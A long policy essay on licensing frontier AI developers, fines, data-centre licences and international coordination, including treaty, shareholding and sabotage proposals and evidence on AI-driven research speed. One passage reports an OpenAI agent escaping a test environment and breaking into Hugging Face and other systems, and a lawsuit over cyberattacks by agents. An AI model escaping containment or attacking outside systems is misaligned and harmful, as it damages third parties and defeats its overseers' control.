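A licensing law needs a rule for who has to apply. Most proposals use the amount of computation in training, because a developer can estimate it in advance and an inspector can check it. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). That much training costs about $140 million, assuming $2 an hour for each H100 chip running at 40% of full speed.

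Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get the same capability from less computation. The bill as introduced would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't extend it to smaller models if those become dangerous. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier state bill in 2024 because it selected models by size rather than risk. The expert report that followed agreed that regulators should also consider risk tests and how widely people use a model, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025). Regulators can't test a model before it exists, so a licence to train has to rely mainly on compute. A licence to run or sell the model can then depend on test results.

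If a state worries that a company will leave, the most useful licence condition is probably that someone outside the company controls its outgoing network traffic, so that its managers can't copy the model weights abroad. The company should also have to prove that it can shut a model down.

Both California and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would leave inspections to licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. The developer would normally choose and pay its auditor. Rif Saurous, who works for the auditing non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's advisers suggest that state officials might assign the auditors instead, which seems much better given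 what happened with Boeing.

A suspension has to take effect quickly, and an appeal must not delay it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, then a final order lasting 90 days that could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington. For a company with $65 billion in yearly revenue, a mistaken 45-day order against all its products would block about $8 billion in sales. But an order would more likely cover one model, and the company can be compensated for lost sales.

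The expiry dates and the burden of proof also make it harder for officials to use a suspension as punishment, a realistic concern after the treatment of Anthropic this year.

Investors will want licences that are hard to revoke. On 1 December Congress sent the president a bill that limits the government's power to withdraw permits granted by earlier administrations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). The bill covers infrastructure and environmental permits, not AI licences, but a law on licensing data centres would still have to say clearly that a safety licence can be withdrawn.

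### Why the data centre needs a licence too

If a government requires a licence only to sell AI services, a company that sells nothing doesn't need one. Requiring developers to have a licence to train AI systems would legally cover such a company, but the government would have to learn about the training run from the company itself.

A data centre licence would put duties on the operator of a large site as well as on the AI developer. The operator would have to register the site, find out who its customers are and refuse a big training run unless the customer showed its own licence. It would also have to switch the machines off if the regulator ordered it to. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed, would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who could train a covered model, and keep the ability to shut down those customers' computing.

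A cloud provider such as Amazon has little reason to risk its whole cloud business to help a customer like Anthropic break the law. Google and SpaceXAI mostly use their own group's data centres, so the data-centre owner would be less independent of the developer. The licence would still apply, because it covers what happens on the machines whether or not anyone buys the result.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), American chip rules had a similar gap until the November rule on remote access, because Chinese developers who couldn't buy advanced chips could rent them abroad.

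It is hard to choose the right size threshold for a data centre. About 8,000 H100s running for a year at 40% of full speed would perform 10²⁶ operations. With cooling and networking, they would draw roughly 11 megawatts, about a ninetieth of New Carlisle's capacity, and many ordinary data centres are that big. A regulator would do better to count AI chips than megawatts, and to add up each customer's use across sites so that a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting its training among several data centre owners. Even then, the licence would help control training and services with millions of users, but not a stolen copy running on a single rack.

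### What exists in December 2026

Almost none of the present rules for frontier AI are licences.

| Measure | Status | Must a developer get permission first? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | No, but the Commission can act against a model afterwards |
| China's rules on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Yes, in practice, for services to the public |
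| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Apparently not |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | No |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations, with a bill drafted | No, but the state could order a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; under revision | No, though auditors would need a licence |

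The EU has the widest reach over foreign companies. Its AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, so that officials have someone to deal with. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks, but it doesn't have to wait for approval.

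The European Commission's strongest power is in Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets it request that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The developer has a right to be heard, normally before the decision. If it ignores the request, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company might therefore decide to pay the fine rather than recall its model.

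China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under its 2023 rules, services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice the regulator tests a chatbot and decides whether the public may use it. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. It can also have foreign services blocked if they don't comply with the rules. The rules don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in China.

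The American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and any frontier developer to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. To reduce opposition, its author dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's law is similar but allows 72 hours for incident reports. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors count Illinois's law, along with these two, as a frontier-safety statute.

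California has since started to set up an inspection system. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that a law on independent verification organisations was enacted on 9 September. On 18 November, Governor Newsom published recommendations that go much further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. The state would set the standards itself, require independent testing at every stage from training onwards, and be able to cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

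Under a California proposal, the state could order a dangerous model shut down when the developer can't or won't contain it. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that developers would prepare for shutdowns with their cloud providers, and that the state admits models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to stop.

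California currently has no such power. Newsom wants the legislature to pass these measures before he leaves office in January, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly if the legislature doesn't.

Federal policy is still mostly voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, under which the companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". A company that broke it would embarrass itself but could still operate, because it doesn't need a licence. In July the administration was also considering a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,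 2026). American stockbrokers generally have to register with that authority, and it can bar them from the business. An AI equivalent would be a licensing body if membership were compulsory.

Congress has several draft AI bills, and the disputes over them are largely about whether to override state laws. In June, Trahan and Obernolte proposed a bill with a three-year ban on state rules for model development. Industry, labour and civil society groups objected to parts of it, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes. A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

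The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan is now rewriting it so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and is adding audits of AI that helps build new AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Trump remains president, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

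A clause in the original FRONTIER Act would make the act's emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If that clause became law, Commerce could no longer use an export letter for that purpose. It could still send one citing concerns about foreign military intelligence, as it did to Anthropic in June.

### What a fine costs and what a market is worth

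For a company with $65 billion in yearly revenue, a little less than Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.95 billion. If a fifth of its revenue came from the EU, losing that market would cost it $13 billion a year, almost seven times as much.

The company would also save the cost of serving those customers, so it would lose only the profit from them. If it keeps 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after those costs, leaving would cost it $5.2 billion a year, and it would rather pay a $1.95 billion fine every year. It would leave only if it kept less than 15 cents. A fine of this size therefore works more like a tax on disobedience than like a ban, and a credible threat to close the market is much stronger.

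The FRONTIER Act's fines have the same weakness. A company that ignored an emergency order would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. One violation would cost at most $3.65 billion a year, or 5.6% of this company's revenue. A company that thought its new model was worth hundreds of billions might choose to pay that. Deliberate violations would also be crimes, which would probably worry the executives more than the fines.

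Whether complying with a rule costs a company more than its profit from that market depends on how much of its business the rule affects. Complying is usually cheap if the company can sell Europeans a separate version. But a rule that affected the whole business, such as an EU demand to delay training the next model, would reduce worldwide profit. If Europe supplied a fifth of revenue and margins were equal everywhere, the company would leave once complying cost more than a fifth of its worldwide profit.

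Small countries have much less power over the company. In a country that provides 2% of its revenue, the company sells $1.3 billion a year. If that country copied the EU's fine of 3% of worldwide revenue, a single fine would exceed a year of the company's sales there, and the company would probably leave.

Companies faced with a state's conditions have sometimes met them and sometimes withdrawn a product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later after adding an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. Canada passed a law that year to make large platforms pay publishers for news. Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. News was worth more to Google, whose search engine is much less useful without it, so Google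 agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year.

### A company that keeps its best system to itself

Market rules leave a large gap because a company can use its best model only internally. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*. A recital to the law (text that helps courts interpret it) also excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights.

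An unreleased model can still harm outsiders. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI software platform Hugging Face and other systems. One of the two models it used was an internal prototype, which nobody could have withdrawn from the market because it had never been released. A lawsuit comes after the damage, as when California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents.

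Suppose the $65 billion company sells last year's model in Europe and keeps a far better one for its own engineers. A European ban on the better model would cost it no revenue. The EU could instead pass a law barring a company from selling any model unless inspectors could also examine its internal systems. That would put the $13 billion at risk again, and the company would probably let the inspectors in.

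Refusing a company a license to sell AI would give a state leverage only while the company needed the money. Jane Street, a trading firm with about 3,000 employees, earned $20.5 billion from trading in 2024. A company whose internal system earned even two thirds as much from trading could replace its entire European revenue without selling AI to anyone. It would still need licensed brokers and exchanges, but an AI regulator would have no authority over them.

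California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop internal use in an emergency, but only "large" developers would face an annual audit and have to report risks from internal use. To count as large, a company must have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence said when it started in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A company that followed such a plan could spend $10 billion of its investors' money without becoming a "large" developer. It would then be exempt from the audit and reporting duties, though not from the emergency orders. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test.

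An American university needs a federal licence to run a small research reactor even if it never sells electricity. States could similarly require a licence to train and run the most capable models. A licence required only for sales would not cover a company that developed superintelligence and kept it for its own use.

### Who benefits, and who leaves

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Critics suspected he wanted to keep out competitors. A big company can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a small one, and it has more chances to influence the rules.

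European privacy law provides some evidence for this. Garrett Johnson and two colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors in the week after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

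That regulation covers very small firms as well as very large ones, while a frontier licence could exempt small firms. A licence that cost $20 million to get would ruin a start-up with a $20 million budget but add only 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. The cost of chips already keeps out nearly everyone who would need the licence. The objection is stronger against a regulator that can refuse a newcomer for vague reasons, so the law should list the grounds for refusal and set a deadline for the decision.

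Whether licensing drives companies away depends on what triggers the licence requirement. If a rule applies to everyone who sells in a market, a company cannot easily escape it by moving, because it must still follow the rule to sell there. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI developers but continued to do business in Europe. It did withhold some products, and the licence terms for its Llama 4 models, released that April, gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU. Companies therefore sometimes delay or withhold products in Europe, which is a much smaller step than moving their headquarters.

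A rule based on where a company's researchers work is easier to avoid than one based on where it sells. One proposed California ballot measure would have created a commission that could delay new AI capabilities, with fines of up to 20% of a company's California revenue, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*. But the text in the California Attorney General's *AI Worker Protection* would have covered a company only if it did substantial frontier research in the state, for example by having its main research site or at least 100 frontier AI staff there. A company could have escaped the measure by moving its researchers to Nevada, even if it kept selling to Californians.

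A federal licence would be much harder to avoid, because the company would have to leave the country and give up its chips there. It could still train its next model in a country without a licensing law, if it could get the chips. To discourage that, the United States could bar anyone from selling or running a model in America unless its developer had met the licence's conditions when training it abroad. A company that moved to avoid those conditions would then lose its American customers as well as its American data centres.

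## Coordination between states

Even a country with a very large market can't keep a company from settling elsewhere. The company's bargaining power at home depends on its best offer from abroad, so one willing and capable host can make the restraint of all the others ineffective.

### Three possible hosts

Suppose a company would be worth $1,000 billion at home if its government imposed no rules, and three other countries want it. These illustrative figures already allow for the cost of moving and the risk that the move fails:

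| Possible host | What the company could expect to be worth there |
|---|---|
| Large industrial country | $900 billion |
| Gulf state | $700 billion |
| Small island | $300 billion |

The home government can impose rules that cost the company up to $100 billion before the company does better by moving to the industrial country. This limit stays at $100 billion if only the Gulf state and the island promise to turn the company away, because the company would not have chosen either of them. If the industrial country makes the promise and the Gulf state doesn't, the limit rises to $300 billion. If both make it and only the island is left, the limit rises to $700 billion.

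The more states join such an agreement, the more the remaining ones gain by staying out. While the industrial country is bidding, the Gulf state has to add more than $200 billion in subsidies or other favours to win the company. Once the industrial country stops bidding, the Gulf state competes only with the home government. If the home government's rules cost the company $400 billion, the Gulf state could take almost $100 billion of the company's value in taxes or shares and still attract it.

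Now suppose the Gulf state is the only host left and nobody will sell it advanced chips. The company could bring its model weights and run a few copies, but it could not serve millions of customers or train a successor. If that cut the company's expected value there to $50 billion, the home government could impose rules costing up to $950 billion, even though the Gulf state had promised nothing. Founders who cared more about building a superintelligence than about money might go anyway, but they would have trouble building it without chips.

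The United States already makes access to chips depend, in a small way, on where a company has its headquarters. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an article on a news aggregator, reports that the November rule on chips for Malaysia and four other countries exempts companies with American headquarters. If that is right, an American company can build in Malaysia without a licence, but would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters there.

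### Five governments and one supply chain

A few states can control the supply of advanced chips because very few companies can make them. An American company, usually Nvidia, designs the chip. TSMC in Taiwan prints the design onto silicon with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines. Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals and some of the other equipment. The chip also needs fast memory, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

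In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that TSMC makes most AI chips with versions of one process, and that probably only two or three of its plants support it. Inspectors could monitor so few plants fairly easily, and a company trying to escape national jurisdiction could not build its own.

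Relying on this supply chain has two problems. First, China is building its own and already makes some notable AI chips, so a company that moved there would depend less on the five governments. Second, the other suppliers are attractive hosts themselves. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are rich, have good engineers, and might like to have a frontier company. They would have to agree both to refuse chips to other hosts and to turn the company away.

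### How allies restricted chip-making equipment, and what got through

The closest precedent is the effort to keep advanced chip-making equipment from China. States normally coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that keeps a common list of sensitive goods. But the group decides by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, could block new controls. The United States therefore negotiated separately with the Netherlands and Japan.

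The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping EUV chipmaking machines to China since 2019, after American lobbying. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own firms' sales of other advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The firms complained that foreign competitors would take the business. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding, but they have never published its text. Each government then wrote its own rules. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began to require them for the more advanced of ASML's older-generation machines in September.

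Chinese chip makers used the eleven months after the American rule to stock up on chipmaking machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. The older machines were also more useful than the regulators had assumed. SMIC used them to make the advanced chip in Huawei's 2023 phone by printing the finest layers in several passes.

The American, Dutch and Japanese export control lists did not match. In October 2025 a US House committee reported that Chinese companies had spent $38 billion with the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Much of this spending was legal, partly because Dutch and Japanese firms could sell to Chinese customers that American firms had to refuse. South Korea did not adopt matching controls on memory chips. By the time the United States extended its own rules to Korean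 memory chips in December 2024, Chinese companies had already stockpiled them.

Know-how also got past export controls. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine with help from former ASML engineers. The machine generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

These controls slowed China down, and it still can't buy an EUV machine. But states would do better to agree before a company announces its departure, because if they began negotiating only then, the company could spend the following months buying chips. Early agreement may be hard, because the Dutch and the Japanese had their own worries about China's army, and an American company that moved to Norway would alarm them much less.

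### The global minimum tax as a model

Tax authorities have dealt with a similar problem. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational groups with at least €750 million in yearly revenue should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The scheme does not require the consent of tax havens.

Suppose a French group makes $1 billion in a haven that taxes profits at 5%. Leaving aside an allowance for local staff and buildings, this is 10 percentage points below the 15% minimum, so the group owes another $100 million. The haven can collect this itself. If it doesn't, France collects it from the parent company. If France had not joined, other members where the group operates could collect it and split it. The haven therefore gains nothing by keeping its rate low for such groups, because they pay 15% anyway and another government gets the difference.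 Ireland raised its rate for large groups from 12.5% to 15% in 2024, and Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% in 2025.

Member states would agree on a standard of inspection for the most capable AI models. A host that inspected its companies properly could be their only inspector. If it didn't, the other members would require the same inspection before they let the company sell to their citizens, rent their data centres or buy their chips. A lenient host would then have little to offer, since the company would be inspected anyway. The host might decide, like Ireland and Bermuda, to do the work itself.

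The comparison with tax fails because a government can collect unpaid tax years later with interest, but inspecting a model after a disaster is too late to prevent it. The other members also need something to withhold, so a company that sold nothing abroad and already had enough chips could ignore them.

The minimum tax also shows how much such a scheme depends on the largest economy. The United States never adopted it, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American firms. In January 2026 the other countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from everything except the minimum taxes that host countries charge on profits earned within their borders. An AI scheme with a similar exemption would miss most frontier companies. But the exemption would not protect a company that had left the United States, and the US government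 would have good reason to help enforce the rules against it.

### A treaty that bans superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit which thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. They argue that no country can solve the problem alone. In 2025 they estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused, and that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused. Their draft treaty is therefore meant to include every country, with the United States and China in charge.

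The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and a run that size would cost only about $1.4 million. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The drafters think this is necessary because each year better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, after five years a developer could match a banned model with a training run too small to need approval.

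Within 120 days, each member would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a declared building. Private owners could keep their chips but would need permission and two weeks' notice to move them. This would make it very hard for a frontier company to leave with its hardware or quietly assemble more abroad.

Inspectors would check how owners use the chips, with the help of cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites. Scher and colleagues think the agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Whistleblowers could get asylum for themselves and their families. Given credible evidence of a violation, the treaty's executive council could demand access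 to a site within 24 hours.

Countries that stayed out of the treaty normally could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, though they could rent monitored chips in member states. If a government or company anywhere tried to build a superintelligence, any member could act against it. The member would normally start with sanctions, but could go on to launch cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy a data centre. A company that moved to a non-member would therefore gain no protection under the treaty. It could not plead harmless intentions either, because under the draft, any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence.

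The draft is weakest in how it deals with its two leading members. At first the executive council would consist only of the United States and China, and it could order a surprise inspection only if both agreed, so each could block inspections on its own territory. Either could still spy on the other and act on what it found, but bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state is far more dangerous than sending inspectors.

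The legal basis for attacking non-members is also doubtful. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many governments think this right covers only an actual or imminent attack, and a training run in a small country would hardly count as one. Above all, both governments would have to want the treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that the governments don't want it now, and propose starting with smaller steps such as exchanging information.

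### Shares in place of a ban

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of human work. He wants to give other countries a stake in the leading companies by letting people and governments everywhere buy shares. The model is for the period before full superintelligence.

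Most of the duties would fall on the host state. It would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. It could still regulate the company and block unsafe products. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, and buyers of those shares might have to be citizens of countries that accepted common rules on responsible AI. A single country's stake might be capped at, for example, 20%.

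Bostrom argues that letting foreigners buy shares in the company would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. Rich foreigners with shares would also have a reason to defend the company's property rights and might be less inclined to sabotage it.

The proposal provides much less verification than the treaty. Shareholders would rely on the company's reports, its board and the host state's regulators, perhaps with government representatives inside the company. Other governments would get some physical security if the company put data centres on their territory, because they could seize those data centres as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. Bostrom also suggests that several governments might jointly hold the keys to a remote switch for critical chips.

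Countries that stayed out could still build their own AI, and the United States could still deny them chips. Bostrom concedes that shares would not be enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects, but he hopes they would make those projects less urgent.

However, a share gives its owner a right to profits, not to the technology. After the June 2026 order, owning part of Anthropic would not have restored a foreigner's access to its models. Anthropic has since listed its shares, which brings it closer to Bostrom's model, but the founders' special share still lets them outvote everyone else on most matters.

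His model would also make a company more independent of its home state. The promise not to nationalise and the data centres abroad would protect the company from an abusive president, but also from a government with a good reason to take control. The model suits a situation in which people trust the company's managers more than they trust governments.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to restrain one another without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival get far ahead, because the rival might use a superintelligence against it or lose control of the system. Since each side knows this, neither would try to pull ahead. They call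 this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The sabotage would start with spying. Hackers or bribed employees might then secretly damage a training run, for example by corrupting its data. If that failed, the state could launch an open cyberattack on the cooling system or a nearby power plant, and finally bomb the data centre. Companies could try to build underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long, and they say saboteurs could still get in through the network or the staff.

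States would have few formal duties. They should make clear what they would attack and in what order, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. A state could use the threat of attack to demand inspections, which would let its rivals prove that a data centre served only ordinary customers. AI systems might one day do these inspections and report only whether the site complied, without revealing the company's secrets.

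Because the strategy rests on threats, a country can't avoid it by refusing to sign an agreement. A company that moved from Texas to a small country might be in more danger, because a rival that attacked it there would not risk war with the United States. The United States could also sabotage it. Separately, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep advanced chips from terrorists and small hostile regimes.

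The threat of sabotage works only if states can tell when a project has become dangerous, and nobody knows where that point is. A government might start a war over a harmless training run, or wait until the system was finished and its weights were already in several countries. Sabotage also tends to delay a project without ending it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium.

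*Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would ban and because a treaty without verification would be ineffective. MIRI's later draft treaty addresses much of this objection with inspections and the threat of force. Under the treaty, states would agree to inspections in advance, whereas under the sabotage strategy they would accept them to avoid an attack. The treaty seems safer if the two powers can agree to it, since inspectors can clear up a false alarm before anybody attacks.

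### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The real talks are much more modest. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Despite its name, the dialogue is about AI in general, because the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

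On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported only an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, and its scope and operation were still unclear. There is no clear public record that the dialogue has held a formal session of its own.

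Bessent then told CNBC that both leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In China's account, relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control.

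Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on what its companies may build. At the summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Three days earlier, his government had tightened its chip controls, and China had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says the summit produced no major breakthrough. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

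A useful next step would be for the United States and China each to promise not to take in a frontier company fleeing the other. Both have an interest in this, since China undid the sale of Manus and Washington would strongly object if an American developer moved to Shenzhen. Each could easily check whether the other was keeping the promise, because a frontier company needs too many chips and people to move unnoticed. The United States would have to turn away companies like Manus, which American investors would dislike, but the agreement would rule out China as a host for fleeing American companies. China is the only possible host with a large chip industry outside the allied supply chain.

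### The United Nations

The UN has so far concentrated on studying AI. In 2024 an advisory body to its secretary-general recommended a scientific panel, help for poorer countries and better coordination. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue between governments. Neither can inspect data centres or give orders to companies. Bostrom thinks it could take years or decades for such bodies to grow into something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

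The Security Council could act faster, because its decisions can bind every UN member, including states that never signed a relevant treaty. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to have laws that stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could oblige every state to refuse to host a company that was building superintelligence without a licence. This would suit the problem well, because it would target a private company without restricting the great powers' own projects. But any of the five permanent members could veto it, and France or Russia might prefer to host the company.

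Many states have also enforced Resolution 1540 poorly, because they lack the money or don't see the danger as their own. A small state might pass the required law on AI and never send an inspector. Chip suppliers would then still have to do most of the enforcement.

### States that want AI of their own

The number of states that could host such a company is growing while diplomatic talks continue. The June 2026 letter that took Fable 5 offline gave foreign governments a concrete reason to want AI that the United States can't switch off. It is hard to tell how much they have built in response, since the large programmes predate the letter.

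The EU has planned since 2025 to support up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies. The South Korean government is also paying several domestic teams to train national models. The Gulf states are building AI infrastructure as well.

These programmes are still small for a frontier company. If each chip does the work of two and a half H100s, the five European sites together would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. Most of the chips will come from Nvidia, so the United States could restrict later deliveries. But the programmes provide buildings, grid connections and trained staff, which a newcomer would otherwise need years to assemble.

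They also give governments a motive to invite an American company. A government that has spent billions on data centres and still has no frontier model might find this much easier than catching up. But the company may not like the terms, because a state that wants its own AI wants to control it. A company that left the United States to escape such control could face the same demand in France or South Korea.

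The United States could reduce this competition by guaranteeing its allies access to American models if they promise not to take in a company that leaves. After June, the allies would probably want a guarantee that Washington couldn't cancel with another letter, such as large data centres on their own soil with copies of the models inside. That would make them less dependent on Washington, but it would also give a departing company a place to move to.

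## Whether advanced AI could make a company stronger than states

Export controls, frozen bank accounts and agreements between governments all depend on a company needing chips, electricity, land, money, skilled people and protection, and getting them from states or from firms that obey states. A superintelligence might reduce some of those needs, but so far there is good evidence about only one, the need for skilled people.

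### How much of the research AI already does

In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Their completion rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) points out that some of the improvement may have come from researchers giving the agents different tasks.

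People still come up with most of the important ideas in AI research. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, the company's September model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. These are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest that the company could keep working after losing many employees, and that its researchers would find it easier to lose colleagues than compute.

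METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October and interviewed about 15 of its staff for a report published on 5 November, which KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* summarises. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Its main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

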